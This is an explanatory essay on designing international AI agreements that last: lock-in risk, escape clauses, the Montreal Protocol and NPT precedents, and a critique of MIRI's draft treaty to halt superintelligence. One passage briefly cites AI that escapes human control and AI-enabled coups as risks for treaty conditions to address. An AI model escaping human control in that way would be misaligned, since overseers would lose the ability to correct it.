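Some philosophers and AI researchers worry about lock-in on a far longer timescale. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill uses "value lock-in" for events that cause one set of values to persist for an extremely long time. Those values could be bad. If slave-owning societies had been able to fix their values permanently in the 18th century, later generations could not have abolished slavery.

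Institutions have always changed partly because the people who run them die, disagree and make mistakes. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could remove those sources of change. In their account, digital storage could preserve a detailed description of an institution's goals without errors, and later AI systems could interpret and pursue those goals as faithfully as the original systems did. They argued that such an institution might last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

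AI could entrench power even without an international agreement. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warned in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group might use AI to seize control of a country. Today even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. A leader who replaced them with AI systems would depend much less on their consent. An international agreement that limited such uses of AI might therefore prevent a worse lock-in than the one it created.

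The long-term argument is speculative. It assumes that developers will learn to give AI systems stable goals, which they cannot yet do reliably, and that no rival will overthrow the institution. No existing AI agreement comes close to creating such an institution, so the argument is more relevant to what governments should avoid in future, such as a treaty body that enforces its rules with AI systems and that no later generation can overrule.

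*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that governments could commit themselves by using AI agents that follow their instructions except where this would breach a designated treaty. This would partly automate enforcement. A new government whose ministries depended on such agents would find it harder to weaken the treaty in practice while remaining a member. It would also find it harder to act on a reasonable new interpretation, unless it could retrain or replace the agents. If it could do that easily, its partners would have little reason to trust the commitment.

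An ordinary treaty can also entrench power, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did for the five countries it allows to keep nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would have a similar effect if it let the leading countries keep their most powerful systems and barred everyone else from building comparable ones. It might still be worth having if it prevented a catastrophe, but the excluded countries would have good reason to resent it.

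### Locking in a procedure or a rule

Governments can make a procedure durable without locking in every rule it produces. A substantive rule is a requirement on members, such as denying China chips above a certain performance, while a procedure is how members make, check or change such rules. Officials can use a durable procedure to replace an outdated chip threshold, but they may have to renegotiate the treaty if the threshold is written into it.

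The Non-Proliferation Treaty combines the two by making the ban on new nuclear powers a treaty obligation and leaving the details of inspection to separate agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that a real AI agreement might also leave out the technical numbers, which its draft treaty includes as best guesses to make the draft more concrete.

A procedure can last and still produce very little. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit where the United States and China agreed on their AI incident channel produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the summit's working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating. A future government might keep the channel open for years without using it to agree on a limit.

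Procedures also distribute power. Requiring unanimity protects countries from rules they dislike, but it lets a single member block necessary updates, as Russia has done in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Giving the United States and China extra votes might persuade them to join, but they would probably refuse to give them up later. A bad voting rule can be harder to fix than a bad chip threshold because the countries that benefit from it can use it to block reform.

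Some substantive rules may deserve to be hard to change. The case for lock-in is much stronger for human control of nuclear weapons than for any particular limit on computing power. Governments are quite likely to discover in a few years that they set a chip threshold in the wrong place, but they are unlikely to discover that they should have let an AI system launch nuclear weapons without human approval.

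## How could an AI agreement last without freezing bad rules?

An AI agreement has to survive governments that dislike it and still let its members correct a chip threshold they set at the wrong level. These aims conflict because rules that are hard to loosen are usually hard to update too. Negotiators in other fields have eased the conflict by limiting how long an agreement lasts, letting members suspend it briefly, or making its technical details easier to change than its purpose.

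### Agreements with an end date

*The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016) examines a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Fixed terms are typical, appearing in more than 80 percent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones. The typical agreement also has a withdrawal clause but no escape clause, which would let a member suspend its obligations without leaving or breaking the agreement. The fixed terms are surprising if governments make promises believable mainly by limiting their own future choices.

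Koremenos argues that governments often do not know how an agreement will divide the gains. In the model in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, they find out by living under it, so the less they know at the start, the more they want a limited term and a chance to renegotiate. If results also vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement ("noise"), governments learn little from experience and have less to gain by renegotiating. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* tested a related model on a random sample of agreements and found fixed terms more common where governments faced more uncertainty and were more averse to risk.

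AI involves a lot of both uncertainty and noise. If five years of limits passed without a catastrophe, governments would struggle to tell whether the limits had prevented one or the danger had never existed. The findings also concern what governments choose to sign, not whether it lasts.

An end date gives considerable power to whoever is in office when it arrives. New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years. The first Trump administration left office without extending it. President Biden took office 16 days before its expiry and agreed to the full extension with two days left. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

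### Why a costly escape can keep an agreement alive

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, used a mathematical model to work out when an escape clause helps. In the model, two countries both do better with low tariffs than with high ones, but each would do best by raising its own tariffs while the other kept its tariffs low. Domestic companies also press each government for protection, and this pressure varies unpredictably from one period to the next.

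Without an escape clause, a country that raises tariffs permanently loses the other country's cooperation. A government therefore complies only while its immediate gain from cheating is smaller than the value of future cooperation. A single year in which the gain is larger ends the agreement, even if both governments would later want to return to it.

The clause lets a government raise tariffs temporarily if it visibly accepts a penalty. The other side tolerates this because it may need the clause itself one day. Suppose, using invented numbers, that future cooperation is worth 40 to a government, and cheating would gain it 15 in an ordinary year and 60 in a crisis.

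| Penalty for escaping | Ordinary year | Crisis year | What happens to the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No escape clause | Complies | Cheats, for a net gain of 20 | Ends in the first crisis |
| 10 | Escapes, for a net gain of 5 | Escapes, for a net gain of 50 | Survives but restrains nobody |
| 25 | Complies | Escapes, for a net gain of 35 | Survives with occasional lapses |
| 50 | Complies | Cheats, because escaping would gain only 10 | Ends in the first crisis |

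The penalty has to be more than 15, or the government uses the escape clause every year, and less than 40, or it prefers to cheat in a crisis. This example holds the value of future cooperation fixed. In the full model, that value falls as governments use the clause more, but a moderate penalty still works better than a very low or very high one.

A government pays the penalty because its partner would otherwise stop cooperating, so no outside authority has to collect it. An international body only has to confirm the payment. For example, a country that uses the main escape clause in world trade rules has to negotiate compensation for the exporters it hurts or accept equivalent barriers against its own goods. Rosendorff and Milner add that the clause makes agreements easier to conclude, since governments bargain less fiercely over terms they can occasionally set aside. They support the model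 with examples from trade and exchange-rate agreements but leave systematic tests to later work.

Two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. First, it assumes that political pressure in one period doesn't depend on pressure in the period before, so a crisis usually passes. But a President elected on a promise to scrap an agreement may want to escape it every year for four years. Second, the model treats an escape as temporary. A government can lower a tariff again, but a company that trained a powerful AI system during a one-year escape would still have the system. An escape clause would therefore suit reporting deadlines better than a limit on training.

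### How the Montreal Protocol tightens its own limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members add a chemical to the list by adopting an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. They can change the schedule for a chemical already on the list by adopting an "adjustment", which needs no ratification and normally binds every member six months after formal notification.

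Members must first try to reach consensus on an adjustment. If they fail, they can adopt it by a two-thirds majority of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. No country has a veto, and neither group can outvote the other. In practice, members have adopted every adjustment by consensus, perhaps partly because holdouts knew they could lose a vote.

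The original Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the members agreed to end almost all use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to the start of 1996. In 2007 they moved up the phase-out of HCFCs, the first generation of substitutes, by about ten years. Members have now phased out roughly 99 percent of the ozone-destroying chemicals that the protocol controls.

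Amendments have been slower. In 2016 the members agreed to add HFCs, a later group of substitutes that warm the climate. The US Senate approved the amendment only in September 2022, by 69 votes to 27. By then the United States was already cutting HFCs under a statute that President Trump signed in December 2020 as part of a spending bill.

US law also supports the adjustments. Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990 to require the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its schedule if the protocol's members tightened theirs. The statute matters because American courts might not enforce decisions that an international body makes after the Senate has voted on a treaty. In 2006 an appeals court refused to treat a decision by the protocol's members on methyl bromide, a pesticide, as binding domestic law.

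The Montreal Protocol had advantages that an AI agreement would lack. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, came to support a phase-out. Scientists can also detect violations by sampling the air, which would not reveal a secret AI training run. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Later work traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

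### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25-year trial

The United States and the Soviet Union had wanted from the start to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. Italy, West Germany and others were reluctant to give up nuclear weapons permanently before they had seen how the treaty worked. As a compromise, the treaty called for a conference 25 years after it took effect in 1970. A majority of members would then decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, but they would not have the option of letting it lapse at that point.

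When members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in 1995 to decide how long to extend it, many developing countries preferred further fixed periods. They thought the nuclear powers would take their promise to disarm more seriously if those powers had to keep asking for renewal. A Canadian resolution to extend the treaty indefinitely had more than 100 sponsors, enough to win a vote, but a divided vote would have weakened the treaty. South African diplomats and the conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, helped arrange a bargain that members could accept without a vote.

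The treaty became permanent. In return, the nuclear powers accepted stronger review meetings and a set of disarmament goals, including a ban on all nuclear tests by 1996. The conference also called for a zone in the Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. Negotiators finished the test ban on time, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never taken effect. The Middle East zone still doesn't exist. When these promises went unfulfilled, the countries that had given up periodic renewal had less leverage.

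The trial period let governments with doubts join, and the options in 1995 were all extensions, so any disagreement would have been about how long to extend. An AI agreement could copy both features, but its members would be wise to make it permanent only after any promised benefits are delivered.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The most detailed AI proposal to test against these precedents is the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for halting the development of superintelligence. The draft contains fifteen articles for an agreement led by the United States and China. They describe their numbers as best guesses.

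The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about three times as many to train. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse. The draft would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

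Governments would have 120 days to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities. Inspectors would check how operators used the chips and track new chips from the factory onwards. Members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the agreement.

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern by consensus. It would appoint the head of a technical body for a four-year term. That official could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Only the Council could amend the articles, and it would hold a review conference every three years.

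The agreement would have no end date. A member could leave with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

### What could a hostile new government do?

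Suppose the United States joined, and a President who opposed the agreement then took office.

| Part of the draft | On the first day | After a year | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training limits | Stop enforcing them | Have let companies train far larger models | Have let companies sell and copy those models worldwide |
| Chip monitoring | Turn inspectors away | Have missed four quarterly updates to the chip register | Have replaced most monitored chips with untracked ones |
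| Governing bodies | Veto an inspection of a suspected American site | Have blocked the budget | Leave the technical body without a head when the term ends |
| Updating procedure | Veto any tightening of the limits | Have let every emergency change lapse after 30 days | Have sat through a review conference without agreeing to anything |
| Withdrawal | Give notice | Leave, and refuse to surrender any chips | Run data centres outside the agreement, at the risk of sanctions or attack |

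A breach on the first day is the most dangerous. Based on estimates from Scher and colleagues, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the banned threshold in under three hours. At that rate, it would take about 12 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule controlled model weights. A year's notice would not protect other governments, which would have to rely on inspectors detecting the breach immediately and on Washington fearing Beijing's response.

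Obstructing the agreement would be slower but mostly lawful. Inspections at short notice need the Council's consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The same rule lets either country block a stricter training limit, so the President could severely weaken the agreement without breaking it by refusing to update it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If the research ban failed and that trend continued, after four years a training run at the legal limit could produce a model that would have needed 81 times as much computing power at the start.

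It would help to reverse the default, so that the training limit fell each year on a fixed schedule unless the Council agreed to stop it. A veto would then keep the limit falling. The Council could also take in more members and adopt technical changes by a double majority, as the Montreal Protocol allows. No government should be able to veto inspections of itself. Washington and Beijing might well refuse to join on those terms.

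None of the treaties surveyed in Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the conditions under which its members should end it. Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement to limit computing power, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

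Finke would also let members leave with four months' notice, so that if a country outside the agreement suddenly began to catch up, they could respond before it overtook them. Four months is roughly the fastest anyone has built out a frontier data centre.

These terms would make a mistaken limit much easier to correct, but they would also make the agreement easier for a hostile President to end. Any five-year period includes at least one American presidential inauguration, and a new government could end the agreement just by refusing to extend it. A better compromise might be a fixed first term, followed by automatic renewal unless a large majority of members voted against it.

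### Objections to the draft

Verification is easiest for the largest data centres, which have distinctive buildings and power lines. Scher and colleagues expect it to become quite difficult for clusters of fewer than 100 H100s. They also think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Inspectors would need physical access at first, because reliable monitoring built into the chips is, by their estimate, two to five years away.

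Research would be harder to police than chips, because a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI without attracting attention. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that it is hard to tell benign AI activities from dangerous ones. The draft also lets people keep running existing models because, as of August 2025, they did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much by themselves. That judgement is more than a year old, and according to the draft, monitoring is likely to get harder as models improve.

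The United States and China, whose consent matters most, have shown no sign of agreeing to the proposal. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the proposal concedes this and suggests starting with smaller steps: a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then advance notice of large training runs, and only later limits. MIRI also keeps a memo, updated in October 2026, of Chinese statements in favour of international AI governance. Beijing gives up very little by making such statements, compared with letting American inspectors into its data centres.

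Other countries might object too, because they would have no vote on amendments and the draft would authorise attacks on data centres in countries that never joined. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could deter or stop non-members from racing ahead. This may well work against a small country, but it does not give India or France a reason to accept rules that two other governments can rewrite.

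A mistaken halt could also be very expensive, since Scher and colleagues say it might last for decades. They think even a 10 percent chance of human extinction justifies this. Someone who puts the chance far lower will find the withdrawal terms alarming. The United States and China would both have to agree to relax the limit, and a government that wanted to leave because the danger had proved exaggerated would still have to surrender its chips. That requirement does the most to deter reckless governments from leaving, but it would also deter a government that had good reason to leave.

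### Which design features have the best evidence?

No study has compared these features directly, so the order below is a judgement based on how strong the evidence is that each one helps a commitment last. Features with stronger evidence may not be more useful for AI.

| Rank | Design feature | Best evidence | Is it in the MIRI draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Domestic statutes that carry out the agreement | National controls outlived CoCom, and the Clean Air Act backs the Montreal Protocol | Partly, through penalties for banned research |
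| 2 | Limits that members can adjust without new ratification | Montreal's members have tightened theirs repeatedly since 1990 | Yes, but with an American and a Chinese veto |
| 3 | Benefits that stop on exit | Montreal's members restrict trade in listed chemicals with outsiders | Yes, access to chips |
| 4 | Independent technical staff | Gray found that bodies with capable, autonomous staff were more likely to stay active | Partly, since the Council can overrule them |
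| 5 | Ratification with support from both parties | The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years after an 88–2 vote | No |
| 6 | A trial term that continues by default | The Non-Proliferation Treaty | No |
| 7 | A costly escape clause | A formal model and the practice of trade agreements | No |
| 8 | Surrendering equipment on exit | None | Yes |

Implementing statutes come first because they have worked in several fields and do not depend on a President's goodwill towards other governments. For AI, Congress could make it a legal duty to license chips and admit inspectors, and tell BIS to follow any tighter limit the members adopted. The statute should leave the numerical limits to the agreement, or Congress would repeat its mistake with satellites. A President could still enforce the law weakly.

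Adjustable limits have the best record of any way to keep rules up to date, but that record comes mainly from one agreement with unusually good substitutes and monitoring. Russia's use of its veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement supports the case against giving members a veto.

If leaving an agreement meant losing its benefits, some countries would have much stronger reasons to stay than others. Most countries cannot make advanced AI chips, so losing access to them would hurt badly. The United States designs most of these chips but depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make them. If the agreement included both suppliers, a President who opposed it would risk losing their support by leaving.

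The evidence on technical staff is correlational, and active organisations may attract better people. Still, the Montreal Protocol's members base their adjustments on regular assessments by expert panels, which makes it harder for a government to dismiss a tighter limit as a rival's demand. The technical body in the MIRI draft would be more useful if its head did not need both Washington's and Beijing's approval.

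Ratification with support from both parties probably helps an agreement last, but its effect is hard to separate from the agreement's popularity. President Johnson signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Senate approved it under President Nixon by 83 votes to 15. A treaty with that much support might have lasted without the vote. Waiting for two-thirds of the Senate could also leave a willing government with no agreement, so it makes sense to start with a statute and an executive agreement and seek the two-thirds vote later.

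Surrendering chips on exit comes last because Scher and colleagues found no close precedent for it. They also mention stronger versions, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips. These might restrain even a President willing to break the agreement on the first day, but each country would have to give its main rival the power to disable its data centres.
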